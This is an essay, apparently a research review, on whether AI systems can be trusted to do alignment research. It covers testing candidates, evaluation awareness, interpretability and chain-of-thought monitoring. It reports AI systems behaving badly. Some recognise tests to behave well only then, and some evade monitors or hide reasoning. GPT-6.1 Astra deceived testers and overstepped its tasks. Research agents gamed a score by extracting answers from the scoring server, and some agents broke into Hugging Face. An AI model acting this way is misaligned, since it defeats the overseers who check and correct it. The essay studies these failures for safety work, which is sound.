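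The small steps work only if *K* keeps up with capability, and others doubt that it does. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but judges the improvement too small to match the higher stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but still considers the problem unsolved. Herd goes further, telling Transformer that good behaviour in chatbots and limited assistants is very little evidence about far more capable systems that work on their own.

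### Whether a useful system is already dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that the steps cannot start low enough. A third point on the scale, *D*, is the level at which a misaligned system could do catastrophic harm. He holds that *D* is no higher than *R*, so any system able to do the necessary work is already dangerous.

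Yudkowsky makes the general argument in MIRI's *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. He argues that a very weak system would be safe but wouldn't stop another company from building a lethal one six months later. To prevent that, somebody must use AI for a task large enough to change the whole situation. Nobody has named such a task that a system too weak to be dangerous could do, and he concludes that none exists. It follows that the first time people run a system capable of such a task, a serious mistake will kill everyone and leave no second try.

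That argument is about stopping rival developers, which is a different task from alignment research. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to research in an interview that Carlsmith quotes. To solve alignment, he said, a system would need to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, and to think in detail about how AI systems fail. A system with those skills would be well equipped to deceive its developers and escape their control. He thought having AI work on making humans more intelligent would be less dangerous, because the system would need to understand only biology. He expected even that to end in disaster.

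Carlsmith reports that Nate Soares, also of MIRI, has endorsed another reason for the same conclusion. Good researchers keep asking what they are trying to achieve and why. An AI that asked these questions about itself might decide that it wanted something its developers didn't intend. On this view, the danger comes from the thinking that research on any subject requires.

Leike's target, a system that matches human alignment researchers, looks much safer by comparison. Human experts know about AI design, psychology and security, and none of them could take over the world. Yudkowsky says an AI could probably escape control merely by producing output for humans to look at, but he is talking about systems generally much smarter than people. But a developer would run thousands of copies of the system at high speed on its own computers, and together they could be dangerous even if no single copy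 was better than a good human researcher.

Leike and Yudkowsky also disagree about *R*. Leike puts it at human level, which is right if people lack only speed. Yudkowsky assumes that developers will turn to AI for something they were not close to working out themselves, in which case *R* is above human level and nearer to *D*.

Carlsmith expects any AI able to cause a loss of control to also be able to do top-level alignment research. One reason is that an AI that seized power would eventually have to solve alignment for itself, to make sure its successors served its aims. He infers that somebody will probably have an AI capable enough to do this research for at least some period before any loss of control.

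Carlsmith's claim is compatible with Yudkowsky's, though it sounds like a rebuttal. Yudkowsky says that a system able to do alignment research is dangerous, and Carlsmith says the converse, that a dangerous system is able to do the research. If both are right, AI becomes dangerous at the same point that it becomes able to do alignment research.

| Order of arrival | Who is right | What developers would face |
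|---|---|---|
| Research ability clearly first (*R* below *D*) | Leike and Carlsmith | A period in which a misaligned researcher could not do catastrophic harm |
| Both together (*R* equal to *D*) | Yudkowsky and Carlsmith | A capable researcher that they cannot afford to misjudge |
| Danger clearly first (*D* below *R*) | Yudkowsky | Dangerous systems that cannot yet do the research |

Leike's argument therefore needs more than Carlsmith's claim, because it requires research ability to come first, and by a wide enough margin for the research to get done. Developers can safely discard a bad candidate only in that case, and being able to do so is one of the requirements for a best-shot problem. In the other two rows, developers may have only one try.

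Developers have some influence over which row they end up in. Strict limits on what the system can access, and better security elsewhere, raise *D* because a misaligned system then needs more ability to do great harm. Human help with the hardest parts of the research lowers *R*.

The useful abilities may also be separable from the dangerous ones. Carlsmith argues that a system can scheme only if it understands its own situation, makes and carries out plans, and has long-term goals. Alignment research has a long-term goal, but a system working on one piece of it may need only a short task and little knowledge of the world around it. If serious science makes AI scheme by default, non-scheming systems should fail at serious science, which can be tested. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that current models were probably not scheming.

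He concedes to Yudkowsky that alignment research touches on more dangerous subjects than most science does. But he replies that training on internet text has already exposed models to these subjects, so using models for alignment adds a risk he considers worth taking. This addresses the worry that models will learn about dangerous subjects better than the worry that they will become skilled at them. A model that has read about computer security is much less dangerous than one whose developers have made it excellent at finding weaknesses in their own safeguards.

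### Relying on a method nobody has tried

Michael Dickens argues in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* that one can reject the plan without settling any of this. He relies on two rules of thumb. If people do not know how hard a problem is, it is harder than they think, and if nobody has used a technique before, it will work less well than they think. He considers it unacceptable to rely on an untried technique for a problem of unknown difficulty when failure would be catastrophic. He imagines NASA trying to reach the Moon before anyone has invented metalworking. Its engineers have no idea what could replace their wooden rockets, but they feel encouraged because they have switched from maple to oak.

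The rules sensibly correct for optimism, but they don't specify how large the correction should be. A developer who gives the plan a 0.9 chance of success should lower that figure, and the rules allow either 0.8 or 0.1. In the rocket example, the right figure is zero because wood could never have worked. But the example fits alignment only if today's methods are like wood rather than crude early metal, and Leike and his critics disagree about that.

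The method is also less novel than it was, since AI systems now do a good deal of alignment research under supervision. But nobody has tried relying on AI research that people cannot check. Dickens's argument still has force there, because success on work people can check is limited evidence about work they can't.

Dickens's rules apply just as much to unaided human research, which has never aligned a superintelligence either. They are reasons against building superintelligence by any method now in view, and they don't favour human researchers over automated ones. Dickens would probably not mind that conclusion, since he objects to companies treating the plan as a good enough reason to keep building towards human-level AI and beyond. He can respect a developer who admits that the plan is terribly risky but thinks a rival would do something worse, though he believes that developer is mistaken.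 He wants every company to begin its safety plan with such an admission and to press for global regulation that would make the plan unnecessary.

So the argument counts heavily against building a more dangerous system in the expectation that automated research will make it safe, but not against using today's models for research that people can check.

### What to ask a developer for

Someone judging a plan of this kind could ask the developer to put six things in writing:

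1. The research tasks that the system will do, how good it must be at each compared with human experts, and which decisions people will keep.
2. The unsolved problems that it is supposed to solve, and why research at that level would be enough. If the answer is speed, the developer should estimate how many years of human work the problems would take.
3. The results that nobody will be able to check, and what the developer will build or release on the strength of them.
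4. Separate evidence, for those results, that the system is not scheming, is giving full effort and reports its uncertainty accurately.
5. The worst that the system could do if it were misaligned, given its abilities, the number of copies and everything it can reach.
6. The findings that would make the developer abandon the plan, and what it would do instead.

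## Testing whether the first system can be trusted

Developers need to test whether a particular system deserves trust, because writing down what people must take on trust does not show this. They could build several candidates and keep the first that passes, but if the test sometimes accepts a bad system, extra attempts can help only up to a limit. That limit depends on both the candidates and the test.

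### Why more candidates cannot replace a better test

Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training a trustworthy system, and each idea has a 0.2 chance of working, independently of the others. The developer trains a candidate using the first idea, tests it, and moves on to the next idea if the candidate fails. The test passes 90 per cent of trustworthy candidates and 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones (its false-pass rate). These numbers are illustrative. MacDermott (2025) uses the same set-up in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, with a 0.1 chance per idea.

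Each round can end in three ways:

- The candidate is trustworthy and passes: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
- The candidate is untrustworthy and passes: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- The candidate fails and the developer rejects it: 1 − 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.74.

These are the chances *g*, *b* and *r* in the earlier formula for repeated attempts, so the share of accepted systems that are trustworthy is

*P*(trustworthy | accepted) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69

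If the first nine candidates fail and the tenth passes, the tenth is exactly as likely to be trustworthy as the first would have been had it passed.

| Illustrative case | Accepts a trustworthy system | Accepts an untrustworthy system | Accepts none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, 10 per cent false-pass rate | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Up to ten candidates, 10 per cent false-pass rate | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
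| Up to ten candidates, 1 per cent false-pass rate | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Up to ten candidates, perfect test | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Testing ten candidates instead of one makes accepting a trustworthy system about 3.7 times as likely, but it makes accepting an untrustworthy one more likely by the same factor. The extra tests are therefore worth running only if the first one was. If accepting no system has a value of zero, and accepting an untrustworthy system is more than 2.25 times as bad as accepting a trustworthy one is good, then testing even one candidate has a negative expected value, and each further candidate lowers it.

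To see what would help, it is easier to work with odds:

odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of trustworthy systems ÷ pass rate of untrustworthy systems)

Here the odds start at 1 to 4, and the test multiplies them by 9. A test that passed every trustworthy system would multiply them by 10, which raises the 0.69 only to 0.71. Cutting the false-pass rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the 0.69 to 0.96. Doubling each idea's chance of working to 0.4 raises it to 0.86. For numbers like these, a developer gains most by reducing false passes, even if the test then rejects some good candidates.

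A second test can catch untrustworthy systems that pass the first. If each test passes 10 per cent of untrustworthy systems and their errors are unrelated, 1 per cent will pass both. MacDermott notes that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good one, although two tests that miss the same systems are no better than one.

He also accepts that the starting odds may be much worse. If only 1 per cent of candidates are aligned, and aligned candidates are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a system that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned.

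### Candidates that share a flaw

Ten ideas from one company are unlikely to be independent. A reader of MacDermott's post expects a lot of correlation because alignment may be easy, in which case many of the ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do.

In the extreme case, either all ten candidates are trustworthy or none are, and the chance that they all are is still 0.2. A developer who tests up to ten candidates then has a 0.20 chance of accepting a trustworthy system and a 0.52 chance of accepting an untrustworthy one. Testing up to ten rather than one raises the first chance by only 0.02 but the second by 0.44, because when none are trustworthy, the developer is in effect retesting the same bad system until the test makes a mistake.

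In this extreme case, one failed candidate lowers the chance that the others are trustworthy from 0.2 to less than 0.03, so a sensible developer who noticed the first failure would change the method rather than train another version. MacDermott replies to his reader that testing matters only if some ideas work and others don't. He doubts that every idea would work even if alignment is easy, so he still expects testing to help.

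The test's errors can also be correlated. Suppose all the untrustworthy candidates have the same flaw, and there is a 0.1 chance that the test can never detect it and a 0.9 chance that it always does. Ten tries then give about a 0.80 chance of success. The chance of accepting an untrustworthy system is about 0.08, hardly more than with one try. Repeated attempts are most dangerous if the test's errors are independent from one try to the next. If the test can never detect the flaw, the risk is present from the first candidate, and more testing of the same kind doesn't reveal it.

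### Training a system to pass

MacDermott's main concern is what developers do when a candidate fails a test. They can discard the candidate, as the model assumes, or they can use the test in training, penalising the system whenever it fails.

He illustrates the difference with Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French. Both test for this by having people translate one sentence. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate it, and the first person to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. Anyone who sees it can look up the translation, so the winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

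MacDermott assumes that a small change can turn an untrustworthy system that fails the test into an untrustworthy system that passes. If so, penalising failure in training resembles Bob's poster. Every candidate then passes, and the chance that an accepted system is trustworthy falls back to its value before the test, which is 0.2 in this example. He admits that this assumption is a judgement about how training behaves, whereas the figure for discarding failed candidates follows mathematically from the set-up.

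| Illustrative case, up to ten candidates | Accepts a trustworthy system | Accepts an untrustworthy system | Accepts none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent candidates and test errors | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| All candidates trustworthy or all untrustworthy | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| One shared flaw that the test always or never detects | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Developer trains every candidate to pass | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

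Real development falls somewhere between Alice and Bob. Developers usually look at which ideas scored well and try something similar, so the test gradually influences the systems it is meant to evaluate. MacDermott concedes this, but says that in ordinary machine learning it causes far less distortion than training on the test directly. Developers can also keep some tests entirely out of training. If a system improves only on the tests they trained it on, they have probably removed the symptom without fixing the underlying flaw.

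### How good behavioural audits are

Nobody knows the false-pass rate of the tests developers use today, because measuring it would require knowing which accepted systems are untrustworthy. The best substitute is to deliberately build untrustworthy systems and count how many the test catches. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that researchers call these systems "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other easily studied species used in biology.

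*Calibrating alignment evals*, an online essay, argues that a pass rate means little unless we know how much misalignment the evaluation catches. Passing 97 per cent of an evaluation is much less reassuring if the evaluation catches 60 per cent of misalignment than if it catches 99 per cent. In the model above, an accepted system would have a 0.36 chance of being trustworthy if the test caught 60 per cent of untrustworthy systems, and a 0.96 chance if it caught 99 per cent.

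Anthropic has tried the method on its own pre-release audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the company had trained to sabotage it, and raised no alarm about two harmless models.

The audit caught all three saboteurs, but three is a very small sample. A test that missed half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. To be 95 per cent confident that a test misses fewer than 10 per cent of saboteurs, testers would have to catch 29 different saboteurs in a row. For fewer than 1 per cent, they would need to catch 299. A scheming system would also sabotage covertly, and Anthropic didn't train these models to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that the audit would probably notice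 if current Claude models were *overtly* trying to sabotage the company.

Developers have made their audits much larger. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the main automated audit ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, and the model improved on essentially every alignment measure. An audit of this size could still miss a rare fault. If a model misbehaved in one session out of 10,000, a random sample of 2,300 sessions would contain no misbehaviour about 79 per cent of the time. An auditing agent searches for misbehaviour, so it should do better than a random sample. But an automated researcher would work through far more than 10,000 sessions, so even a fault this rare would probably appear in its work.

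The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has designed tests closer to the job in question. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside a leading AI company and examined whether they sabotaged safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The study also examined whether the models could distinguish tests from real use, because good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence if the model can make that distinction.

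### When a model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is harmless in a trustworthy model, which would behave the same way regardless, but an untrustworthy model could use it to behave well only during tests.

Suppose an untrustworthy system recognises the test half the time and always passes when it does, but otherwise passes 10 per cent of the time, as before. The false-pass rate then rises from 10 to 55 per cent, and the chance that an accepted system is trustworthy falls from 0.69 to 0.29. Building more candidates cannot make up for this, and larger audits help only if they include some scenarios that the system does not recognise as tests.

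In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported a rise in evaluation awareness. Anthropic has since reported further increases. *Section 4a* puts the increase from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at about 30 per cent. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more than earlier models did. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded. It said the model does not always put either into words, so counting a model's remarks about tests understates how often it recognises one.

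The same assessments also report better behaviour. Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on most alignment measures. Mythos 5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than every other earlier Claude model. These scores could mean that models are becoming more trustworthy or that they are getting better at spotting tests, and behavioural scores alone cannot separate the two explanations.

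*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's evaluation awareness. It also objects that most of the evaluators were models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that the system card states some verdicts more confidently than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, and it praises Anthropic's candour.

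Developers can at least partly correct a model's awareness of tests, as Anthropic showed by removing the training data that had increased it in Claude Opus 4.5. Another remedy is to test models on real work. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by simulating more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

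Realistic tests of this kind are probably the best behavioural evidence for an automated researcher, since they resemble the job it would do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, recommends them in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but expects that models will eventually detect even these. Developers can only build them from past data, which always differs in some ways from a model's future work.

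### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from the activity inside it. Hubinger gives a reason to expect this to be more reliable than watching behaviour as models become more capable. They can get better at *acting* aligned during a test, but it is not clear that they can get better at not thinking about the fact that they are acting.

Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether these are honest mistakes, but Anthropic's interpretability analysis of its internal activity indicates that the model knows it is overstepping at the time. The difference between knowingly overstepping and misjudging the limit matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to rely on a system's research.

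There is also some evidence about detecting deliberate concealment. A reader replying to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points to probes, which are simple detectors that researchers train on a model's internal activity. Probes were very successful at detecting deception in "sleeper agents", models that researchers had built to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. But a probe that finds a flaw researchers planted in a model may not find one that arose by itself.

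Interpretability is also far from fully explaining what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compares it to neuroscience because researchers can identify many small mechanisms but cannot fully describe how the whole system works. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he doubts that a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations will arrive soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. Developers will therefore probably have to rely on experiments to test the first system.

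Evidence from inside a model can also fail to persuade people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* warns that a researcher who searches hard enough might be able to make any model look misaligned. It still describes uses for such evidence, such as helping people understand why an action was bad. Developers could also use a detector to study ways of removing misalignment, and the more robust the detector, the more useful this would be. If the detector is not robust, they face the same problem as with Bob's poster.

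### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's main bet for checking whether its alignment methods work has been reading this text for signs of misbehaviour.

In Pachocki's account, which closely fits MacDermott's distinction, training rewards the model for its results, not its reasoning. The model then has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning, so developers can use the reasoning as a test they have not trained the model to pass. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly so that nobody would later have a reason to train the chain of thought to look acceptable.

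This protection is weakening. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, the safety report OpenAI published with it, which calls this a substantial decrease in "monitorability". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that monitorability is significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's for most output lengths.

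Pachocki gives three causes:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, so the line between what they train and what they leave alone has blurred.
2. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at controlling it.
3. Models have become much more capable without writing any reasoning down.

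None of these requires bad intent, and the last may be the hardest to reverse, because it comes with general improvement. Hubinger makes the related point, in the discussion under his essay, that monitoring works well if a model has to write something down to complete a task and much less well if it doesn't. He worries that a model may often be able to sabotage research without having to write anything down.

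OpenAI reports that Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when testers pushed it to. The company stresses that it had told the model to try in most of these cases, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking before it produces any words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the prospect that other companies will take the technique further, until humans cannot read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide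 standard for keeping reasoning readable.

Companies can also damage the test by accident. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz identifies one such problem from Anthropic's August report, among others: training exposed the chain of thought to a good deal of pressure from grading. A model trained this way has some incentive to write reasoning that graders like, so its chain of thought is weaker evidence.

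Pachocki hopes that combining the written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to the model's internal activity will recover some of what OpenAI has lost. He still expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general AI progress. He says that being able to check whether alignment methods work is now arguably even more important than the methods themselves. The ranking is the same in the candidate model, where cutting false passes tenfold helped more than doubling the quality of the ideas.

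### A candidate that failed

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This is the clearest recent case of a developer testing a more capable model and deciding not to release it.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the release because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

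Both faults would matter a great deal in an automated researcher, and the model got worse on both as it became better at complex tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, and finds it difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. A system that does research for weeks without help needs a lot of that persistence.

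The case supports the optimistic view in one important respect. The tests detected a problem and the company gave up a planned release because of it, so at least one developer will reject a candidate even when it loses a release by doing so. But the case provides little evidence about the false-pass rate, because only a model that passed and later turned out to be untrustworthy would show what the tests miss.

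OpenAI's next steps also affect how much a later pass would mean. It plans to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. If it finds and removes the cause, the next version may really be better, but if it instead trains the model until the two evaluations come out well, the next version could pass with the same flaw.

### How aligned current systems are

People who disagree about present systems often disagree about the two main numbers in the candidate model: how likely a candidate is to be trustworthy before any test, and how often an untrustworthy one passes.

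When a high share of candidates are trustworthy, the false-pass rate hardly matters. For example, if 90 per cent are trustworthy and the false-pass rate is 10 per cent, an accepted system has about a 99 per cent chance of being trustworthy.

There is a fair amount of evidence on this side. Anthropic's audits and OpenAI's internal tasks both suggest that released models have become better behaved. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clearly presented but wanted more analysis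 in some places.

The reader who replied to Hubinger builds a more general case on such evidence. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, just as engineers learn from a bridge that falls. He expects no single new model to be far enough ahead to take over, because models are expensive and progress is smooth. He also expects bootstrapping to work, because each model is only slightly more capable than the one before. His view implies that alignment comes close to meeting the requirement that failures be harmless.

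Hubinger, who also thinks well of current models, worries that their good behaviour is weak evidence about future systems, because developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem. The misaligned behaviour they have found was easy to recognise because the models wrote their bad reasoning in the chain of thought, hid their aims poorly and misbehaved in artificial scenarios. He expects more capable models to hide misalignment better. The share of candidates that are trustworthy may also fall while more of the untrustworthy ones pass. If only half of all candidates are trustworthy and half of the untrustworthy ones pass, an accepted system has a 0.64 chance of being trustworthy.

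In early 2024 he gave rough probabilities for three ways training could produce catastrophic misalignment. He gave 5 to 10 per cent to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and by late 2025 had lowered this to between 1 and 5 per cent. He gave 10 to 15 per cent to later training that accidentally brings out a misaligned character. He gave the highest figure, 20 to 25 per cent, to training on long tasks that involve influencing the world, such as running a business, where gathering money and power helps a model succeed. In late 2025 he wrote that developers had barely encountered this last danger because they had done little such training so far.

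He also rejects the comparison with bridges. A misaligned model could do irreparable harm even if it couldn't take over the world. If developers use it to design its successor, it could sabotage the safety research and align the successor to itself. Hubinger still wants developers to use automated researchers on the hard parts of alignment. But he says Anthropic relies extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems and is not yet ready to do without it.

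By September 2026 he was saying this more bluntly. Fortune (2026) quotes a public post in which he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Pachocki similarly distinguishes present progress from what developers will need. He considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he warns that progress on alignment may not stay far enough ahead of progress in general ability. He cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of values that OpenAI had taught them in other settings. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer,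 and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that same month. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Less than a year earlier, Hubinger had described a similar danger as mostly still to come. Christiano writes that recent incidents suggest it is more than theoretical.

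Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He says these figures express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model. They cannot be used as the chance that a first system is untrustworthy, because they also depend on how fast AI advances and what developers do with it. He does not think the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he asks people to judge OpenAI and every other developer by behaviour that outsiders can verify. For a first system, that would mean letting outsiders build untrustworthy models that try to appear trustworthy, and publishing how many of them pass the tests.

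## Checking the research the system produces

A developer that is unsure about its first system may still be able to use the system's research if people can check the results. For example, people can check a number's prime factors without trusting whoever found them. Carlsmith distinguishes checking an output from checking the process behind it. A reader can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by working through its claims or by looking into who wrote and reviewed it. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent a story that good. The same story would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were superintelligent.

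Testing the first system is a way to check the process that produces the research. People can also check the research itself, but how much they can verify that way depends on the kind of research.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and three kinds of research

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) separates crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, a distinction it credits to Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, though they would struggle to define what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed, as is probably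 the case when deciding what an experiment on one model implies about a more capable one.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones because asking more people doesn't remove them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it, so a larger panel of them would have made the same mistake. They eventually had to give up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think science usually recovers from such errors because later results expose them. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, since a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

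Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds, according to how people check it.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a measured score improved | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a hidden goal in a model |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Identifying new threats, building safety arguments |

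The classification doesn't depend on how much insight the work takes. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because people could test it with observations and mathematics. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy, futurism and political debate, where disagreements persist. He therefore worries most about conceptual alignment research. He is reasonably optimistic about experimental alignment research, partly because researchers can examine and alter a model far more freely than neuroscientists can a brain, and can run tests at computer speed.

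Bowkis and colleagues are less comfortable with the comparison to physics. Alignment researchers need to know whether a deployed system will do something harmful, and nobody can safely find that out by trying it. They instead measure substitutes, such as scores on honesty tests, and then have to judge what those imply. Both views can be right about the same experiment. It may show beyond reasonable doubt that a new training method makes a model lie less on a test, which people can check much as they check physics. But people may have to settle by argument whether the method will keep a more capable system honest when it could gain from lying.

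### Nine agents and a number to raise

The best evidence on automated alignment research comes from tasks whose results can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic announced in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong model for a future AI more capable than people.

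In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher was a small open model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student had four billion. Simply training the student on the teacher's answers passes on the teacher's mistakes. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

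A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. For example, if the teacher scores 60 per cent and the student scores 75 per cent, but would have scored 80 per cent had it learned from correct answers, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, each in an isolated workspace. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code through a forum. A separate server scored their submissions. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the copies reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

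The two researchers spent less time than the agents: about 112 hours if they worked eight-hour days, or a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But a developer that wants the problem solved will care more about the result and the price than about whether the comparison was fair.

The results on other tasks were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the announcement of the study, reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

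Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system. Performance rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78 on the chat task. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting the model's judgements was too simple. The study offers no evidence that the approach works on production models, though they tried only one method, which isn't enough to show that it can't.

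The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. It told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped programs by the AI model that had written them, because some models' programs were correct more often.
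- Agents trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. If an agent changes one prediction and the PGR rises, the new answer must be right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of research.

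Some of the shortcuts on maths and code also worked on separate test data with different, often harder problems, presumably because both sets contained the same pattern. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Ten known alignment failures

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), guarded much more carefully against such shortcuts. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, privacy violations and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip,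 and receive a score.

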